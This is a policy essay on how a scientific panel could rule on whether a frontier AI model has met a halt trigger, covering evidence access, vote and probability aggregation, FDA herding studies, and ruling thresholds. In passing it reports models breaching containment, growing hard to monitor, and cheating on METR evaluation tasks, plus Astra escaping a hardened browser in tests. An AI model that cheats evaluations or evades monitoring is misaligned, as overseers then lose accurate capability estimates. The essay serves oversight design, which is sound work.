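The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. It asked the recipients, who included developers of some of the most advanced models, how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

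On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. The members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. After the meeting the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and in their safety and security practices.

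Virkkunen told journalists that a further set of specific questions went out on 6 November. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Although the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, Virkkunen said Brussels still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, ECO reported. If so, a panel could receive complete and honest answers and still miss an incident.

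The panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work, and they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The scientists' improvements to the regulator's questions are useful, but the Commission did not announce whether members would see the answers, and companies are reporting on themselves.

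Several groups want Europe to check such reports for itself. Uuk noted that an open letter to EU leaders asked for the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Finland and Estonia called for an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models, and Hungary wanted a team of evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Clearance would make it easier to show a panel sensitive test results, but it would also let governments decide who sees them.

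The UN panel works from existing research and may consult outside experts only informally. It published its brief on the Hugging Face breach more than two weeks before the EU panel's special meeting. A panel that works this way can move fast, all its members can read the same material, and outsiders can check its sources. But it depends on what companies and their testers choose to publish, and a developer close to a halt would have strong reason to publish less.

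### What the 24-hour ruling would require

A panel ruling on the long version of the trigger would need at least the following:

| What the panel needs | Who holds it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the developer's models, including unreleased ones, with evidence of which is most capable | The developer | The trigger applies to the most capable version |
| A working copy of that model with its safeguards off | The developer, which may lend it to testers | The trigger measures hazard |
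| The tasks and their hidden tests | METR, if the agreement uses its tasks | Secrecy keeps developers from training on them |
| The time skilled people took on each task | METR | These times set the scale in hours |
| Full records of the model's runs, with its tools and computing use | Whoever ran the test, and perhaps the developer | Somebody has to decide which runs broke the rules |
| The developer's results on other tests | The developer | They show whether the estimate is plausible |
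| Evidence of whether the tasks leaked into the training data | The developer | A leak would inflate the score |

A panel that saw only published reports could have read METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and applied the trigger's scoring rule. It could not have checked whether METR had correctly sorted the cheating runs, which heavily affect the estimate. It would also have had to take OpenAI's word that no stronger unreleased model existed.

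An EU-style request would help the panel get evidence the developer holds. But the Commission addresses these requests to providers of general-purpose models, and METR is not one, so the panel would depend on METR's goodwill for the tasks, the times humans took on them and METR's own records of the runs. A halt agreement could fix this by requiring the tester to hand over its records as a condition of the job.

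The panel would not need to read the record of every run. A few members with experience of reading such records could check the disputed runs on the longest tasks, which had the most influence on METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. All voting members should be able to see those runs, with the answers to secret tests removed. Members with a conflict of interest would have to step aside from the ruling. Hjalmar Wijk, a member of the EU panel, has co-written METR's research, for example, so he could explain METR's records but would be badly placed to judge them.

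Company engineers could contribute in the same way. The EU panel can hold a hearing with outside parties if at least three members ask for one, and it has to publish the conclusions. There, the developer's staff could argue that a run that looks like cheating was legitimate, and a rival's staff could argue that it wasn't, but neither would have a vote.

If a developer withholds the model or the records, the panel cannot answer the question. The short pause suggested for a spoiled test would suit this case too, but it should last until the panel has the evidence. If the pause had a fixed end date, the developer could keep withholding the evidence until then.

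## Reaching a judgement inside the panel

Even if the developer hands over the model and its records, the members ruling on the 24-hour trigger will probably disagree, for example about whether a run broke the rules or whether tasks leaked into the training data. On a panel of five, the members might write down probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90 that the model has met the trigger.

This example assumes the panel answers yes if its probability is above one half, although the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If each member votes according to their own probability, the panel answers no by three to two and the training run continues. If the panel instead averages the five probabilities, it gets 0.53 and answers yes, which stops the run.

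### Combining five probabilities

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to add them up and divide by the number of members, n:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For our panel this is 2.65 / 5 = 0.53.

The panel could also average the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 0.90 means odds of 9 and 0.20 means odds of 0.25. The panel multiplies the members' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

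O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then P = O / (1 + O)

The five members' odds are 0.25, 0.67, 0.82, 2.33 and 9. Their product is about 2.86, and the fifth root of that is about 1.23, which gives a probability of about 0.55. If the panel instead added the odds and divided by five, it would get a probability of 0.72, because the 9 is so much larger than the other four. A rulebook that only mentioned "averaging the odds" could lead to a dispute over which average to use.

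| Method | Result | Answer, with the line at one half |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | None | No ruling |
| Majority vote | 2 yes, 3 no | No |
| Two-thirds majority needed for yes | 2 of 5 | No |
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.45 | No |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.53 | Yes |
| Average of the odds | 0.55 | Yes |

In a panel with an odd number of voting members, the median estimate is above the line exactly when most members' estimates are, so a majority vote and the median always give the same result. A vote ignores how sure members are, so the member at 0.45, who is nearly undecided, counts as much as the member at 0.20.

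Averaging the odds has one mathematical advantage, which is that the result doesn't depend on whether members update their numbers before or after combining them, as it should be. Suppose a new test result comes in, and everybody agrees that it doubles the odds of a crossing. With the odds average, the panel gets 0.71 either way. With the mean, updating first gives 0.66 and combining first gives 0.69.

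The disadvantage of the odds average is that one member can change it a lot by exaggerating. If the member at 0.90 answers 0.99 instead, the mean rises only from 0.53 to 0.55, while the odds average rises from 0.55 to 0.67. A member who answered exactly 0 or 1 would decide the result alone. Nobody gains much by exaggerating in a scientific survey, but some members of a panel that can stop a training run might think it was their duty. A halt agreement that used the odds average would at least need to cap the answers, perhaps at 0.05 and 0.95.

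A plain vote is therefore safer for a small panel under pressure. The panel should also publish the mean, so that readers can see the case was close if the vote and the mean fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Consensus and majorities

Many scientific panels try to agree before they publish. Seeking consensus makes members explain their reasoning, and governments find an agreed text hard to dismiss. Consensus suits an assessment, because members who disagree can look for wording they all accept, but a yes-or-no ruling has no such middle ground. If our five members split three to two, they could reach consensus only if two or three of them gave up their view, and one determined member could block a ruling. Panels do deadlock, as a World Health Organization committee did in 2022 when it failed to agree on whether mpox was an emergency.

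Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give some idea of when AI experts agree. In late 2025 they put three rounds of questions to 272 experts, who could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts rated on a five-point scale how vulnerable users, developers and others were to 24 AI risks. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of experts came within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of ratings where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". This is despite consensus being easier to reach in the middle of the scale, where a point either way covers three of the five possible answers, compared with two at the top. A panel will mostly have to rule on models near the threshold, which is probably where its members will find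 it hardest to agree.

A majority vote always gives an answer if an odd number of members vote. A supermajority, such as two-thirds, protects against a ruling that depends on one person, but it needs a default for votes that fall short. If the panel needs two-thirds for a yes and treats everything else as a no, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more crossings than with a majority vote. If it needs two-thirds for either answer, a three-to-two split among our five members gives no ruling, and the agreement needs a rule for that case, such as the short pause for retesting.

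Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, the EU's Scientific Panel can send a qualified alert only if a simple majority of all its members vote for it. With 60 members, an alert needs 31 votes, so it fails if 40 people vote and 28 are in favour. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. The regulation also lets the panel use a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects, so not responding would help the alert. A halt agreement should itself specify what silence means, and it should probably require every eligible member to vote.

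The Commission's 2024 draft had required a qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that a simple majority would avoid deadlock, allow faster action and fit the precautionary principle better. It also pointed out that an alert has no automatic consequences for the company. This is a good argument for a simple majority on alerts, but a halt ruling does have automatic consequences, which favours a qualified majority. The standard of proof is also higher for a halt. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the EU panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A panel ruling on a halt has to find that a threshold was crossed.

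### When a majority is likely to be right

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with a right answer. If each member is right with the same probability p, if p is above one half, and if members make their mistakes independently, then the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of members n, the chance that the majority is right is

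P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. With 15 members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 95% of the time.

By the same theorem, if each of the 15 members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further. So majority voting helps only if members do better than a coin toss on the particular question, which nobody can check in advance for a new kind of model.

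Independence is the weaker assumption. Suppose that in half of all cases the 15 members share a single source of error, such as a flawed set of tasks, so that they are all right or all wrong together. In those cases the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member. In the other half, where members err independently, it is right 95% of the time, which makes it right in about 82% of cases overall. Enlarging the panel hardly helps, because even an infinitely large one could not exceed 85%.

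Members of an AI panel are likely to share errors of this kind. For the 24-hour trigger, they would all look at the same tasks, human completion times and records from one tester. If the tester had wrongly sorted the cheating runs, all 15 would start from the wrong number. An agreement could reduce the problem by having a second team run a different set of tasks, and by giving some members the raw records before they see the tester's estimate. Either step would probably improve accuracy more than adding ten members.

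### How the FDA changed its vote

Members can also lose their independence in the meeting itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs and medical devices that are hard to judge. Until 2007 the members voted aloud, one after another, so later voters heard the earlier votes. At a 1999 meeting on Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks, the chairman called on one doctor first, and the doctor admitted having hoped for a later turn.

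Members of FDA advisory committees now vote at the same moment, usually on electronic devices, and then state their votes for the record. The agency worried that later voters would follow earlier ones, perhaps without realising it, and that a passionate audience would make this worse, as its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007) explains.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) compared 375 questions from the old system, in which members voted in turn, with 438 from the new one, covering 10,466 votes. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one. Experts may agree simply because the evidence is clear, so the study used a statistical model to separate that from herding. It estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of votes under the old system would have gone the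 other way if members had relied only on their own view. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones. In the model, voting in turn did worst when members had poor information. A halt panel would be in that position when judging a model that nobody outside the company has used for long, and few of its members would have ruled on such a case before.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, suggests that reduced herding explains only part of the fall in unanimity after the change to simultaneous voting. The study covers 563 FDA meetings between 1999 and 2016, with 1,091 voting questions. It used software to measure how widely the meanings of the words in the transcripts spread, as a gauge of how many different matters members raised. Discussions became broader after the change, and the extra breadth accounted for a little over half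 of the fall in unanimity. Quieter members spoke more, and members asked one another more questions. The study's explanation is that people who can't wait to see how others vote have more reason to find out beforehand what the others know.

The researchers also followed up 215 drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. Manufacturers withdrew or discontinued 6 of the 70 drugs from the old system for safety or efficacy reasons, and 5 of the 145 from the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety notice, 14 of 43 later received one under the old system and 6 of 68 under the new. The difference in boxed warnings remained after adjusting for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on the market, but the difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant.

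All the committees switched at once, so the study has no control group, and something else that changed around 2007 may have contributed. It also counts only bad drugs that committees recommended, which correspond to missed crossings on a halt panel. It cannot count good drugs they wrongly rejected, which correspond to false alarms. Still, committees recommended slightly more drugs after the change (72%, up from 67%), so they had not simply become stricter. The study is fairly good evidence for a change that takes almost no money or effort.

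Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* studied an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when voting was simultaneous. The evidence for those meetings is weak (P = 0.045), but a panel can address this by drawing lots for the speaking order.

### Asking for probabilities in a structured way

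Expert elicitation is a careful procedure for getting numerical estimates from a panel, used in place of a show of hands. The oldest well-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation. The method's weakness is that experts may move their answers towards the middle because they are tired of being outliers, and the result looks like agreement.

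The IDEA protocol lets experts talk, but only after they have committed themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI in these steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads the background material alone, makes a first estimate and writes down the reasons.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator collects the estimates and steers the conversation to the points where they differ most.
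3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and may keep the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Panel members do not have to agree with each other. If their judgements will end up at 0.20 and 0.90 anyway, this approach seems a better use of a day than drafting a compromise.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a version of this with nine cybersecurity experts, who estimated how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would help attackers, for example by raising the chance that an attack succeeds. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

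They also tried using language models in place of the experts, which would make elicitation much faster. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but the models predicted less total risk and were less uncertain, and both gaps widened at higher levels of AI capability. Relying on the models could therefore lead a panel to miss a halt that is needed. It would also be odd to ask a company's model whether to stop its successor.

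Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly about harm. On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if governments and companies carried on as they were, and at 12% with pragmatic countermeasures. The interval describes uncertainty about the group's average, so individual estimates may have varied much more. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, since it includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The study shows that hundreds of experts can produce such estimates within months, but a panel ruling on a capability threshold would need to ask them about hazard rather than risk.

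### Weighting the experts

The methods described so far count every member equally. The classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Each expert answers seed questions from the field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

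Two scores follow. The calibration score measures whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges about as often as it should: for a 90% range, nine times in ten. The information score rewards narrow ranges. The weight is proportional to the product of the two, so a member who is always right because the ranges are enormous gains little. The panel's probability is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

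with weights that add up to one.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the performance weights using 80% of each study's questions and scored the combined judgement on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted judgements were slightly less well calibrated (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54) but much more precise.

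In one example from the paper, researchers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200, but the experts' best guesses averaged 533. Combining their full ranges gave a middle value close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. A panel on the 24-hour trigger should therefore ask each member for a range of plausible time horizons, not only a best guess, and use those ranges to work out the probability of 24 hours or more.

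One reason for caution about the weights is that Cooke was testing his own method with his own score. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier test, in which his weights won 44 of 45 comparisons, measured success by the same formula that set the weights, and on the same questions. The newer test fixes the problem with the questions but still uses the same formula. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that performance weights sometimes improved and sometimes worsened human forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States, partly depending on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), there is some evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

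The political difficulty is greater. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), the method put almost all the weight on one or two people. If it gave 80% of our panel's weight to the member at 0.40 and 20% to the member at 0.70, the result would be 0.46 and training would continue. With those weights swapped, the result would be 0.64 and training would stop. Governments that had fought over the seats would not easily accept a method that let one member decide the outcome because of a score on test questions.

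Seed questions can still help. The organisers could ask members to predict how older models did on tasks whose results the tester has kept private, then show each member their score before they make the real estimate. Members who learn that their ranges are too narrow can widen them, without any change to the weight of anybody's vote. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting does not track citations or status, so reputation cannot replace such a test.

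### Publishing the dissents

The FDA considered secret ballots but rejected them. Its guidance says that outsiders should understand each expert's opinion and know whose it is. Disagreements about a halt should also be published because governments should prepare differently for a three-to-two ruling than for a unanimous one. Both have the same legal effect, but the narrow ruling is more likely to change on a retest. Other scientists can then use the published reasons to check whether the minority spotted something the majority missed, such as a misread run.

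Publishing members' names is harder to justify than publishing their reasons. A member whose vote stopped a company's largest project could face lawsuits, lost research funding or pressure from their own government. Fear of this might lead some to vote with the expected majority, which would undo the gain from voting simultaneously. But nobody can hold an anonymous member to account for a hidden interest. One compromise is to keep the early estimates anonymous, as in a Delphi study, and make the final votes public and signed. If states think this is too dangerous, the panel could publish the vote count and both sides' reasons immediately, and the names some years later.

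### When members do not share a model of the problem

All of these methods work best when members differ only in how they read the same evidence. Suppose our five disagree only about whether the test tasks leaked into the training data. They all put the probability of a crossing at 0.95 if there was no leak and 0.10 if there was. The member who gave 0.20 must then think a leak is about 88% likely, and the member who gave 0.90 must think it about 6% likely. This disagreement is large, but the panel can ask the developer for its training records, and the five numbers should then converge.

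Under deep uncertainty, panel members have no such common structure. One member may think that time horizons measure a real and general ability. Another may think that, past a few hours, the curve is an artefact of tidy tasks and the question has no good answer. More records will not bring them to agreement, because they disagree about what the records would show.

The methods then lose much of their justification. A mean of 0.53 no longer summarises a shared picture and may match nobody's view. The odds average loses its advantage, which depends on everybody agreeing how strongly a new result counts. Seed questions about older models identify the members who understood those models, who may not be the ones who understand this one. Nobody can claim that each member is right more than half the time, as the jury theorem requires. Murray and colleagues found that disagreement grew with task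 difficulty, which suggests that this problem will be worst at the frontier, where the triggers are.

A vote still produces an answer, but its authority would then rest mainly on the states' earlier promise to accept it, with little support from any theory of why votes are accurate. Structured discussion is also still useful, because it can show that an apparently deep disagreement is really about something checkable, like the leak.

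When members disagree about how to understand the problem, the panel can rule separately under each view that a substantial group of them finds credible. If the model meets the trigger under all of these views, or under none, the members don't have to settle their disagreement. METR treated cheating in three ways, and its best estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of 24 hours, so the panel's rulings on a 24-hour trigger with no scoring rule would have conflicted. All three estimates were above 10 hours, so the model would have met a 10-hour trigger under every treatment.

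## Turning a probability into a yes-or-no ruling

The five-member panel that averaged its estimates put the probability that the model had met the 24-hour trigger at 0.53. In the example, any probability above 0.5 counted as a yes. A real halt agreement would have to state this cut-off, called the ruling probability, and the choice of cut-off can affect the ruling more than the members' discussion does.

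Assessment panels offer little guidance on turning a probability into a yes-or-no ruling. They have careful ways of stating how sure they are, but an IPCC author never has to decide whether a finding is certain enough to justify halting an activity.

### The IPCC's calibrated language

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for describing uncertainty. One is confidence, which has five levels from very low to very high. To choose a level, IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. No formula links these ratings to the levels, and authors are not supposed to treat confidence as a probability.

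The other scale is likelihood, which uses fixed words for ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale the panel's 0.53 is "about as likely as not". That range includes probabilities above and below 0.50, so a reader who saw only the words could not tell whether the panel's figure passed a 0.50 cut-off. The ranges also overlap, so a probability of 0.95 is both "likely" and "very likely".

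Confidence would still be useful to a halt panel. Members might arrive at 0.53 because plenty of good evidence points both ways, or because they have hardly any evidence and are guessing. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, but 0.53 alone doesn't show which is true. If the panel added that its evidence was limited, governments would know that a retest could change the number a lot.

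IPCC authors do not always follow the scale themselves. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked authors working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports what range of probabilities they attached to certain phrases. For "likely", 50% of the ranges they gave fell inside the official one when the term was paired with high confidence, and 18% did when it was paired with medium confidence. The figures for "very unlikely" were 42% and 20%. The survey was voluntary and respondents could skip questions, so these percentages are rough. But a halt panel should not assume that its members mean the same thing by "likely". The IPCC has not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors apply it inconsistently, according to *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports.

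### How readers misread the words

The psychologist David Budescu has studied for years how readers interpret these terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey.

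The volunteers were in four groups. One had no help, and another could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. The other two saw a range of numbers beside each term in the sentence, either the official range or a narrower one inside it. The median estimates were:

| Term | Official meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
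| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the official ranges only from 53% to 41%. The wording of the test sentences may have caused some of the confusion over the negative terms. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to balance the design, and one stated that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent.

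The same group later ran a larger study, with 25 samples of the public, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. People in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, as Budescu explained in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% read them as intended, or 40% when the numbers appeared beside the words. On average, people read "very likely" as 62% and "very unlikely" as 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

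Budescu would keep the seven terms but change their ranges to fit ordinary usage, and always print a range beside the term. A halt panel has more reason than the IPCC to give numbers. Suppose the ruling probability is 0.10, and the panel announces that a crossing is "very unlikely" and rules no. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 33% will think the panel has broken its own rule. The panel should publish its number and the ruling probability side by side. It should also state the probability of each outcome (0.53 that the model has crossed, 0.47 that it has not), because people react differently to a chance of dying and the equivalent chance of surviving, as Mastrandrea and colleagues point out.

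### Deriving the ruling probability

Let F be how much worse a false alarm is than the correct ruling would have been, and let M be the same for a missed crossing. Let p be the panel's probability that the model has met the trigger.

If the panel answers yes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it answers no, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × M. Yes is the cheaper answer when

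(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the ruling probability, which depends only on the ratio between the harm of a missed crossing and the harm of a false alarm. Somebody has to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed crossing, but they don't have to put a dollar value on a missed crossing.

| Costs | Ruling probability | Panel at 0.53 | The five members voting separately |
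|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is nine times as costly | 0.10 | Yes | 5 yes, 0 no |
| Both errors cost the same | 0.50 | Yes | 2 yes, 3 no |
| A false alarm is nine times as costly | 0.90 | No | 0 yes, 5 no |

The members' estimates run from 0.20 to 0.90 in every row, but the vote goes from a unanimous yes to a unanimous no as the ruling probability changes. (The member at 0.90 votes no in the last row because a yes requires an estimate above the ruling probability.) The choice between the median, the mean and the odds average hardly matters by comparison. All three lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so they can give different rulings only if a miss is between about 0.8 and 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

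The long version of the 24-hour trigger already implies a ruling probability, because it requires the panel to rule on the best estimate of the time horizon. If the best estimate is the middle of the plausible range, the ruling probability is about one half. That treats the two errors as equally bad, which the drafters may not have intended.

METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a panel ruling on the best estimate would answer no. A panel could instead calculate the probability that the true figure is at least the 24-hour threshold. If the uncertainty above the best estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that probability is about 0.12. With a ruling probability of 0.10, the panel would then have to answer yes, even though the best estimate is less than half the threshold. Other reasonable curves give probabilities from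 0.08 to 0.16, so the answer could also be no. A low ruling probability makes the result depend on the tail of the distribution, which testers know least about.

M is the extra harm to expect if training continues after a crossing, not the full harm of a catastrophe. It depends on how likely the new capability is to hurt anyone in actual conditions. So even if the trigger measures only hazard, choosing the ruling probability requires a judgment about risk. F covers the developer's delay and whatever the public loses by getting a useful system late. F is smaller if a good retest ends the halt than if lifting it takes a new round of diplomacy.

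Drafters can also build caution into the threshold, for example by choosing 12 hours when they are worried about 24. If they then lower the probability required for a yes ruling, they count the same worry twice.

### Updating on one test

Suppose the panel members think there is a 0.10 probability that a model has crossed the threshold. They run a test that flags 90% of models that have crossed and 20% of models that have not, and it flags this model.

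Out of 100 such models, 10 have crossed, and the test flags 9 of them. Of the 90 that have not crossed, it flags 18. So 9 of the 27 flagged models have crossed:

p = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 0.33

When there is a one-in-three chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the panel should answer yes if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, it should answer no, even though the model has just failed a test that detects nine out of ten crossings.

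The result depends heavily on the starting point. A member who began at 0.30 would end at 0.66 after the same test. A second positive result would take the first member from 0.33 to 0.69, but only if the two tests' errors are independent.

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, a panel should rule yes at a probability of 0.25 or higher. One that puts the probability at 0.33 therefore rules yes, even though its members think the model has probably not crossed the threshold. Some scientists would refuse to call that a finding.

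### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists cannot avoid deciding whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, because no amount of evidence proves it. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

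Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that their job is to assign probabilities, which other people can combine with their own values to make decisions. He also pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of certainty suits them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

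Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 by looking at what happens before anyone states a conclusion. One of her cases was research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who classifies borderline cases as tumours risks overstating the danger, and one who doesn't risks understating it. So values can affect the data before anybody calculates a probability.

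Jeffrey's position suits the IPCC well, because thousands of people use its findings for different purposes. It suits a halt panel less well, because the panel has to give the answer on which one known decision depends. But the drafters can keep most of it by writing into the agreement the probability needed for a yes. If the panel reports 0.53 and the threshold is 0.50, the ruling is yes. Rudner is right that this involves a value judgement, but the states made it when they set the threshold, before they knew whose model it would stop. Who has the right to make that judgement is a question of legitimacy more than of science.

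Fixing the number in advance does not resolve Douglas's objection. A panel ruling on GPT-5.6 Sol would still have had to classify borderline runs as cheating or honest success, much as the pathologists classified slides. A clear scoring rule settles many of these cases but not all. Members could classify the disputed runs before anyone calculates how each choice would change the time horizon, and publish their reasons.

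When the ruling probability is fixed, members also know which estimates would produce the ruling they want. A member who believes the probability is 0.15 but dreads a halt could report 0.09 to stay below the threshold. Publishing members' reasons would make this harder, though probably not impossible.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

AI companies already judge their own models by a standard that sounds very different from "more likely than not". On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had not found that Astra was Critical, but it tightened its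 security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, and began monitoring the model throughout training and testing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also slowed Astra's development, as its framework required.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still calling the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that material from the benchmark had leaked into training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far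 better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence, but it covers far fewer targets than the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in the first half of the definition. OpenAI still had to judge whether the evidence was enough to meet that part of the definition, and it was judging its own model. It released the model despite ruling yes. The system card, the safety document published with a model, describes Astra as the most capable model OpenAI has ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

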